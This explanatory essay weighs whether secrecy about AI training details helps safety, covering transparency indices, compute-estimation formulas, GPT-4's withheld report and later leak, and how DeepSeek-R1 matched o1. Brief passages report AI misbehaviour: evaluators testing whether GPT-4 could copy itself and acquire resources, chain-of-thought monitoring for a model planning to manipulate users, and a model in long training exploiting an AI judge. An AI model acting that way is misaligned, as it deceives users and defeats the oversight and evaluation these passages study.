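# Whether withholding AI training details helps or hurts safety

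## What AI developers reveal and withhold about training

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data, which it receives as tokens, pieces a few characters long. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model tries tasks and an automatic process adjusts it according to a reward. Training details are facts about how much computing power, money and time a developer used for this process, and which machines, data and methods it used. Developers of the most capable models used to publish many of these facts and now publish few. People disagree about whether withholding them makes AI safer, because facts that could help a rival or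 a criminal build a dangerous system also help forecasters, regulators and the public anticipate AI developments.

### The kinds of training detail

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Related details include the hardware (which chips, how many, and whose), the dates and length of the training run, and the cost. Cost is the hardest to pin down because it can mean the last successful run or the whole project. IBM puts the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, made up of $4 million for data processing, $2 million for trial runs to choose settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for the stages after pre-training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which reports this breakdown, found that only IBM and the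 business-software firm Writer, out of 13 companies, publish what their flagship models cost.

Size means the number of parameters, and architecture means how they connect. In a mixture-of-experts architecture, each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, so the model has a total size and a smaller active size. Data covers the amount of training material, its sources (web pages, licensed archives, users' conversations, text from paid workers, the output of other models), its mix of languages and subjects, and how it was filtered. Methods cover the order of the training stages, the objective of each, the code that runs them, and algorithmic insights, which are ideas that give more capability for the same compute. Reward signals define what counts as success in reinforcement learning, so they directly affect how the model behaves. A developer may also have used distillation,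 which means training one model on the outputs of another, and may or may not name the other model.

Releasing a model is not the same as publishing such facts. Anyone can download the parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, count them and inspect the architecture, but the download doesn't include a record of the data or compute used in training. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open-weight models publish more on average, but there are exceptions. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released weights but ranked in the bottom half, while Writer kept its weights closed and ranked second. A developer can also disclose details in confidence to a regulator, auditor or evaluator that reports only its conclusions. The European Union's AI Act tends toward confidential disclosure. According to Wan and colleagues, it requires little public disclosure from developers beyond a summary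 of training data, and the accompanying Code of Practice only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document.

### How outsiders work out training compute

A developer that keeps its training compute to itself has not necessarily hidden it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the figure. One counts operations, and for language models it reduces to a short formula:

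training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the six from the operations in a single training step. As a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, calculating how the model's error depends on each parameter takes two more operations, and passing the error to earlier layers takes another two. If the model reads the same data several times, each reading adds to the total.

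The other way starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical speed that chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend some time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, puts it at 30 to 50% for large runs and works through an example. OpenAI said that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip to train. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds a day, the chip's peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

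Both formulas describe the same quantity, so an outsider can set them equal and solve for a missing number. A developer that wants to hide one number therefore has to hide several. Suppose a developer reveals that it trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, using 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, but keeps the model's size secret. At 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing by six and by the number of tokens gives about 350 billion active parameters, or between 260 and 430 billion over Epoch's usual range of utilisation. An outsider can also estimate compute from electricity use. Epoch's factors for servers and cooling imply that a 700-watt chip draws nearly 1.4 kilowatts in a working data centre, so the energy a run consumed can be converted into chip-hours and then into compute.

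Estimates of training compute become much less certain when developers withhold details. Epoch AI's 90% confidence ranges extend a factor of three either way where the developer reports the details or leaves only a small assumption to make, and a factor of ten where more is ambiguous. The range widens to a factor of 31 where almost everything rests on credible guesses about hardware and training time, as it does for OpenAI's GPT-4. At that level of uncertainty, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a range of about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, which is too wide to tell which side of a legal compute threshold a model falls on. Even utilisation, the share of the hardware's peak performance that training achieves, is mostly an assumption, since Epoch AI has estimates of it for just 22 models.

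When hardware and data are both unknown, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores. It fits curves relating compute to scores for models whose compute is public, then uses those curves to estimate the compute of models whose developers don't disclose it. Epoch warns that researchers can't use these estimates to study how compute relates to test scores, because the method already relies on an assumed relation between the two.

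### How disclosure has changed

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of what companies reveal. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. (A "foundation model" is a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks.) The average score was 37 in October 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) applied the same indicators to 14 developers six months later, and the average rose to 58. It fell to 40 in the 2025 edition.

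Part of that fall comes from changes in the test. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators as they were, reworked 36 and added 55, often with a stricter standard. They also scored four companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, lists scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the other nine companies average about 49, which removes roughly half of the fall. The totals don't show how much of the rest is due to the stricter standard.

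Other signs of decline do not depend on the scoring. The share of companies that agreed to the researchers' request for a report on their own practices fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP), energy use and emissions in 2024, but none of the three in 2025. Only about half of the companies now describe the stages and objectives of training, fewer than in earlier editions.

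The 2025 results cover flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and developers' scores on compute varied widely. IBM and Writer met all nine compute indicators and were the only developers to state the compute of the final training run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney met none. DeepSeek published the duration of its run and the type and number of its chips but earned no credit for total compute, although a reader could calculate it from those figures with the hardware formula. Wan and colleagues compared the scores with Epoch's estimates and found that the models thought to use the most compute come from the most opaque developers. The firms that disclose their compute have comparatively little to lose. IBM's $10 million and Writer's reported $7 to 8 million are small sums by the standards of the leading laboratories, and a competitor building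 the most capable models would learn little from either.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds a similar pattern in Epoch's list of notable models, which is a curated selection rather than a census. Of the 95 listed models from 2025, developers released 80 without training code and four with fully open training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported model sizes have stayed near one trillion parameters for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates real growth, because the developers most likely to exceed that figure have stopped reporting. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate, kept rising over the same period. The report also cautions that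 recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute are based on incomplete evidence, because American developers do not report theirs.

The same shift appears within OpenAI's GPT series. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's public documents across generations. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters. The GPT-4 report left out such details, and OpenAI has documented later models mainly through product pages and system cards, which concentrate on safety testing and deployment. OpenAI still publishes a good deal about how its models behave, but much less about how it made them.

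### Why developers withhold

Competition is the most obvious motive for withholding training details. Companies have spent enormous sums on chips and data centres, and Wan and colleagues suggest that many regard compute as a core advantage that they would be foolish to describe. Disclosure also carries legal risk. Authors and publishers are suing developers over the use of copyrighted work, Anthropic has settled one such case for $1.5 billion, and a published list of data sources could serve as evidence in the next. According to the researchers, Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for some of their omissions. The last motive is safety, the worry that published training details would let careless or malicious people build a dangerous system sooner.

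The researchers inferred the roles of competition and legal risk, and they think such pressures explain only part of the pattern. IBM met all 34 indicators on the inputs to training, while Midjourney and Mistral met none, and the researchers conclude that much depends on each company's choice. That conclusion may be premature, because IBM is not competing with OpenAI to build the most capable model. Its openness is therefore weak evidence of how much a company in that race could disclose without harming itself.

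A developer that withholds training details for safety is hard to tell from one that withholds them for profit, because in most cases both would do the same thing. A training method that would help a well-funded terrorist group would help a competitor more. The same is true of architecture, data recipes and algorithmic insights, so a developer can sincerely cite safety without giving up anything its shareholders value. The two motives lead to different choices in only a few cases. Safety gives no reason to conceal how much paid data workers earn or which publishers licensed their archives, yet IBM is the only one of the 13 companies that names the sources of its licensed data. Safety also gives little reason to keep information from a regulator that can protect it. A developer that published the harmless details and gave the dangerous ones to such a regulator would provide good evidence of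 its sincerity, whereas withholding everything is consistent with either motive. Secrecy kept for commercial reasons can still improve safety, because it keeps the method from others for as long as the secret holds.

### The two claims, and Bostrom's division of openness

The case for withholding training details is based on the fact that a developer can publish them later but can never take them back once published. Much of the expense of building a leading model goes into finding out what does not work, and a published recipe spares other developers that expense, including reckless ones. It also shortens the leading developer's lead, which a careful developer could use to test a system, fix it or hold it back. On this view, even publishing bare numbers can do harm, since rivals and governments may respond to news of a vast training run by attempting a larger one.

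Those who favour disclosure reply that secrecy hinders a developer's overseers more than its rivals. Only rich companies and states can use a frontier training recipe, and they can hire one another's staff, count chips and power lines, and run their own experiments. Voters, journalists, small regulators and academic researchers can do little of that. Withholding details may therefore delay rivals by months while leaving overseers with nothing to check the developer's claims against. The developer is also a poor judge of its own safety, because its money and reputation depend on the answer.

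In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what greater openness would do. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu routinely presented their latest research in public. He argued that openness is "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", because developers can be more or less open about their source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, with different effects. This gives reason to think that withholding could help safety for some kinds of information and hurt it for others.

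His main worry is about sharing science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work once the rest is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one whose rivals are only weeks behind would lose its lead by doing it. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the work. The same holds if safety reduces performance, for example if the safe version of a system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

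Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion about safety techniques and methods of risk analysis, where openness looks plainly good as long as it does not lead to openness in other areas. Outsiders correct groupthink, and he expects this to matter more for safety than for capability, because a team soon finds out if it has overrated its system's abilities but may not find out if it has overrated the system's safety. Openness about goals and governance also looks beneficial, since competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about what systems can do, and when the next advance will come, is a mixed case because it lets governments and the public prepare but may also intensify the race. Bostrom mentions that developers might share this information with chosen audiences, and adds that advocates of direct democracy would object to leaving the matter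 to insiders.

The effects of sharing science and code also depend on timing. Information released long before the critical stage of AI development would have spread by then anyway, so early openness has few downsides, and a project could start open and close later. But if a project keeps that option, its openness can't serve as a binding promise to share the benefits.

Bostrom's argument is theoretical, and he calls it preliminary. It concerns the period before machines become far more capable than people, and its central step rests on an assumption about conduct, that the leading developer would use its lead for safety. The argument also doesn't separately consider disclosure of a training run's compute, cost or duration. Unlike source code, these figures don't reveal a method, but they improve outsiders' forecasts much as openness about capabilities does. Competitors can also learn from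 them how much spending produced a given result, and may respond by spending more.

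## GPT-4: the report that withheld its training details

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page paper, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that left out most of how it made the model. The report describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI pre-trained it on public and licensed data, then adjusted it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the rankings supply the reward. The company gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4", but didn't say how much each reason counted.

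OpenAI also planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Silicon Republic (2023) reported the plan amid a wave of online criticism. Little more had become public 14 months later. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's *OpenAI* (2024), a scorecard for GPT-4, gave the company zero for data size, data sources, compute, hardware, development time and energy use. OpenAI earned credit for a few items, such as naming the hardware's owner (Microsoft) and describing the stages of training. The index scores public disclosure, so it would not have counted any private briefing.

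### How OpenAI ranked its two reasons

The day after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told James Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding GPT-4's training details (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, Sutskever said, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models became more potent. He gave the same answer in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, a recording published in April 2023, when an interviewer asked whether safety or money had driven the decision. AI was still "in the competitive phase", he said, and models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driver. His ranking is believable because safety would have been the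 more flattering reason to give.

Sutskever's safety argument was mainly about open-sourcing, which would let anyone run a powerful model. The argument is weaker for hiding the number of chips or parameters, since nobody can run a model from those figures. He did not make this distinction. When Vincent asked about training data, Sutskever called it a form of technology and said OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

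In the system card, the safety document attached to the technical report, OpenAI raised a separate safety concern. It worried that the launch would push rivals to hurry and lower their safety standards, which it called "acceleration risk". It recruited forecasters with strong track records to predict how different launch plans would affect this risk. They expected that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly would each reduce it. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait another six. It noted that quiet publicity has limited effect when people can try a striking new capability for themselves. Secrecy about training has the same limit, because rivals could see what GPT-4 did without knowing how OpenAI had built it.

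### What rivals could learn from the report

The report did contain one important fact about training, which was that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It trained a series of models by the same method and measured the loss of each, meaning its error in predicting text. It then fitted a curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, a and b describe how the loss falls as compute grows, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fit the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, it predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal computer code, and the prediction was very close to the actual loss.

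Loss does not directly measure what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It extrapolated from models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded the predictions before training ended. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows an accurate prediction for one group. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It acknowledged that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

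OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on its charts and left out the fitted constants of the curve that predicted loss from compute, so rivals could not work out the size of the run or reuse the curve. Earlier research had already established that loss falls predictably with compute, but the report showed rivals that cheap trials could guide a frontier run. If GPT-4 cost about $63 million to train, as a leak later claimed, a trial with a thousandth of the compute would have cost about $63,000. The report also disclosed that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Knowing that such a result is possible helps rivals decide where to search, even if the method stays secret, and it showed companies deciding whether to fund a much larger model that the investment could pay off.

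OpenAI was more open about the methods it used to make GPT-4 refuse harmful requests. In one method, a copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content. The classification then helped determine the reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI described this procedure and published an example rubric, so it shared a safety technique while withholding how it made the model capable. This is roughly the approach that follows from Bostrom's division of openness.

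### How long the facts stayed hidden

Detailed claims about GPT-4's design appeared less than four months after its launch. On 10 July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) for paying subscribers, and by the next day its contents were on Twitter and Pastebin. According to The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, over ten times as many as GPT-3. It reportedly had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two processing each token, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Most of this matched earlier claims by the programmer George Hotz, but he and SemiAnalysis may have had the same sources, and the figures remain unconfirmed.

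The leaked numbers are consistent with one another. Two experts contain about 222 billion active parameters, not counting any that all tokens share. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training on 13 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Copies of the leak also included hardware figures of about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36% utilisation, which works out at 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two sets of figures had come from separate sources.

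Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a factor-of-31 margin, based on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI records that Inflection, an American competitor of OpenAI, made a more precise claim when it announced that its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, for which Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP. That would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more. Inflection was confident enough to advertise the 40% figure even though OpenAI had never published GPT-4's compute, but it may have relied on the same leak as everyone else.

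### How long the lead lasted

GPT-4 stayed ahead of other models for longer than OpenAI kept the main features of its design secret. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the lead then changed hands 17 times, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's head start was longer than a year, because the company had been preparing GPT-4 for launch since early August 2022.

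OpenAI was also secretive about later models, yet its second-longest lead, with o1, lasted only a little over three months. So secrecy alone doesn't produce a year's lead. It is more likely that OpenAI started a very large training run before its rivals did, and that they were closer behind by the time of o1.

Other developers have since reached GPT-4's scale of training. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above that level, 25 of them from 11 developers other than OpenAI, including companies in China, France and Saudi Arabia. It could not rule out another 22. The count is approximate because Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and inferred several others from test scores or the developer's resources.

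### Whether secrecy slowed rivals

If OpenAI had published GPT-4's full training details in March 2023, few organisations could have used them. According to the leaked account, they would have needed about 25,000 advanced chips for three months, which ruled out criminals, universities and most companies. Patel and Wong argued that the cost was trivial for the largest technology firms, and that the real limit was assembling enough computing power to train a model in a reasonable time.

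Compute has since become much less of a barrier. Lee reported in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) that a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Developers also need less compute for a given level of ability. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates took less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute to train. It scores well above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, on Epoch's index. Better training methods existed by the time many more organisations had enough compute to use GPT-4's.

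Secrecy could have slowed Google, Meta or Anthropic, since a full account of OpenAI's choices would have spared them some trial and error. If the leak was accurate and rivals believed it, withholding GPT-4's size, architecture and hardware delayed them by at most about four months, the time between the report and the leak. The leak was a summary without the code or the data, and secrecy about those may have delayed rivals further.

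Rivals also had their own expertise. Former OpenAI employees had co-founded Anthropic and brought experience of OpenAI's earlier models. In a study of what speeds up AI development, OpenAI listed the transfer of tacit knowledge between scientists, meaning practical know-how that people rarely write down. Secrecy about a finished model does little to stop this knowledge from spreading. The firms most able to catch up had experienced staff, chips and research programmes of their own, so they needed OpenAI's report least.

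Secrecy does not appear to have been the main obstacle to training models at GPT-4's scale. We can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published GPT-4's training details in 2023, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B offers a rough comparison. Meta released its weights in July 2024 and published its training compute and much of its method. Epoch AI puts that compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice its estimate for GPT-4. Before that release, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral, Nvidia and the Chinese company Zhipu had released models that Epoch puts at or above 10^25 FLOP, without a published recipe from OpenAI.

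The comparison is poor in other respects. Llama 3.1 came 16 months after GPT-4, when several companies already had models of similar ability, so publishing its training details gave away less of an advantage. Other developers could also adapt the released weights, so they had little need to retrain the model from scratch. Llama 3.1's effect on the spread of AI is therefore better evidence about releasing weights than about publishing training details.

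Meta's disclosure had a clearer effect on forecasting, by making it easier to estimate what other companies kept secret. Epoch could calculate Llama's compute from its parameters and data, and rates the result as high-precision. It could also use Llama to check its method of inferring compute from test scores. When Epoch held out the true figure for the 405B model, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25. Across all the models Epoch tested, the average error was a factor of 2.2. Epoch then used the method on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

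### How critics and defenders read the case

Critics in 2023 worried mostly about users and researchers. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail, and said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had no experience of snow. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to protect its business but thought it had set a bad precedent. He said GPT-4 would go wrong and researchers would not know enough to suggest fixes. Patel and Wong dismissed the safety reason, arguing that OpenAI kept the architecture closed because others could replicate it.

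OpenAI's defenders can argue that its rivals took about a year to catch up, and that a company that expects its models to become dangerous should learn to keep secrets before then. Sutskever agreed that wider study of the models would be useful, and said that OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access for this. But the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, had only early versions and could not train them further. OpenAI acknowledged that judging these abilities reliably would require testing the final version.

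Schmidt's request and Sutskever's fear concerned different information. A description of the subjects and languages in the training data would have helped Schmidt judge where GPT-4 might fail, but would have done little to help a rival run 25,000 chips. OpenAI withheld both kinds of information. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for keeping details back but worried about the concentration of power. She told Vincent that such decisions should not be up to individual companies and that independent third parties should have a greater role. OpenAI's plan to consult outsiders partly addressed this, but OpenAI would still make the decision.

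## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1: whether secrecy keeps methods from rival states

GPT-4 stayed ahead of other models for about a year, but rivals matched OpenAI's next major advance within months. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing its training method. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method, so outsiders can compare what OpenAI had revealed with what DeepSeek still had to work out.

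### What o1's release gave away

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. This training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI did not reveal the algorithm, the reward, the training problems or the starting model.

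The results were informative even without those details. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the problems. The preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%. OpenAI published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on this exam rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute o1 used to answer. Rivals could conclude that the approach worked, that a larger training run would probably work better, and that letting a model think for longer could also improve its answers. OpenAI also published several example chains of thought, which showed rivals what successful reasoning looked like.

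This was valuable because earlier attempts had disappointed. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, reports that some researchers had tried similar approaches two years before with much poorer results, perhaps because the underlying models were too weak. A company that knew of those failures had reason to doubt that another attempt was worth the money, but much less reason after o1.

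OpenAI showed users a summary of each chain of thought and hid the original, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model. Monitoring matters for safety because reading a model's reasoning might let a developer catch it planning to manipulate a user, but only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look acceptable. Without such training, the reasoning may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want users to see. This is a fair reason to hide the raw text from the public, but it doesn't explain why independent safety researchers shouldn't read it. The software developer Willison objected as a customer, writing in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he found it frustrating to pay for reasoning he could not see.

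### What DeepSeek had to find out

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. They first made R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples from people. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic that a computer could mark, and rewarded it for a correct final answer and for laying out its response in the required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the researchers compared each answer with the rest of its group:

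advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct and all of them follow the format, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, doesn't need a second model to predict rewards. A standard alternative does, and that second model is usually about as large as the one being trained. DeepSeek's researchers had proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization in a 2024 paper, so they had a suitable algorithm regardless of what OpenAI was using.

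R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. But R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, and turning it into a usable product took much trial and error. Guo and colleagues collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning to begin training R1. An early version trained on these examples followed instructions better but scored only 59% on the AIME. Further rounds of training brought the final model to 79.8%. The researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. They avoided using another AI model to judge reasoning problems, because a model in long training learns to exploit such a judge without solving the problem. They did use learned judges for general requests, which a simple program can't mark, but only in the last 400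 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

OpenAI had probably met similar problems, and its solutions would have saved DeepSeek some of this work. We can't infer how much from the 130 days between the two releases, since DeepSeek may have started before o1 appeared. R1 also didn't fully match o1. In the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged R1 worse than o1 in many cases and noted that DeepSeek left out benchmarks on which it did not lead.

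DeepSeek also kept some secrets. Its first account of R1 omitted the compute used. Patel and colleagues think this was deliberate, because the figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people had inferred from V3's published training cost, which had just unsettled the stock market.

### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's outputs

On 29 January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek may have improperly distilled OpenAI's models by training on their outputs. Mercer and colleagues, writing a few days later, found no further analysis or confirmation. They quote the White House's AI adviser, who claimed there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Patel and colleagues also believed that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models.

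DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. They deny that DeepSeek intentionally added OpenAI-generated data in the final phase of pre-training.

In September 2026 the US government made a stronger accusation in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1, and that reasoning was one of the targets. The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because DeepSeek's denial concerns the pre-training of V3-Base, while the agencies refer to V3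 and R1 as a whole, including the later stages in which both models learned from selected examples.

Even if the agencies are right, distillation doesn't fully explain R1. OpenAI withheld o1's raw reasoning, and R1-Zero learned mainly from whether its own answers were correct. The base model also mattered. Guo and colleagues think V3-Base could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because it had been trained on a great deal of written reasoning. Answers from OpenAI's models on the web may have contributed to that training without anyone at DeepSeek intending it.

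### How a method reaches a rival

The evidence in this case best supports independent rediscovery. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Moonshot also trained its model with reinforcement learning and reported a score of 77.5% on the AIME. Google had released a reasoning model a month earlier, and the Chinese company iFlytek released one on 15 January. Distillation is a less likely explanation for Kimi k1.5 than for R1, because the US agencies date Moonshot's distillation campaigns only from "at least mid-2025", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Mercer and colleagues trace many of the techniques in this group of Chinese models to published papers.

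These companies did not rely on OpenAI's method, but they did have its announcement to go on, since all of them released their models after o1 had shown that the approach worked. Patel and colleagues suggest that rivals also caught up quickly because reinforcement learning on reasoning was new, so large gains were still possible with little compute. They expected catching up to take longer once everyone had scaled up the method.

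Events after DeepSeek published its method give some support to the case for secrecy. Five days after R1's release, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described a small-scale replication of R1-Zero. Using a 7-billion-parameter model and only 8,000 mathematics problems, they raised the model's AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%. They used an older algorithm instead of DeepSeek's, which suggests that the choice of algorithm was not critical. DeepSeek and Moonshot, by contrast, had taken four months to match o1. This comparison exaggerates the effect of secrecy, because the Hong Kong model was far weaker than o1 and the team may have started before R1's release. Still, publication seems to help groups with few resources more than it helps a company like DeepSeek.

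Staff movement probably contributed little to R1. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek had about 150 employees and recruited exclusively in China, often at leading universities, so it's unlikely that former OpenAI researchers brought the method with them, though informal contact is possible. Staff movement matters more between neighbouring companies, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Guo and colleagues mark five of R1's contributors as having left DeepSeek. If one Chinese company learns a secret, its staff can carry it to others.

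### Distillation after R1

Distillation transfers a model's abilities, so a rival can catch up without learning how the original developer trained it. Withholding the algorithm or the size of the training run does nothing to prevent this. Hiding the chain of thought helps, because written reasoning is good training material, but the final answers are useful too. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a model from Alibaba. Reuters reported the case in an investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, which Mediafax summarised in Romanian in *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*.

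The accusations have since grown. In February 2026 Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic claimed that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on such extraction. By June it had accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had seen. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* then described a July 2026 attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning through about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the requests did not necessarily succeed, and that Moonshot had denied creating its model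 Kimi K3 by distillation.

Chinese commentators and officials dispute the American interpretation of such activity. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was ordinary practice but that they would act on proven theft, according to Mediafax. Distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of service.

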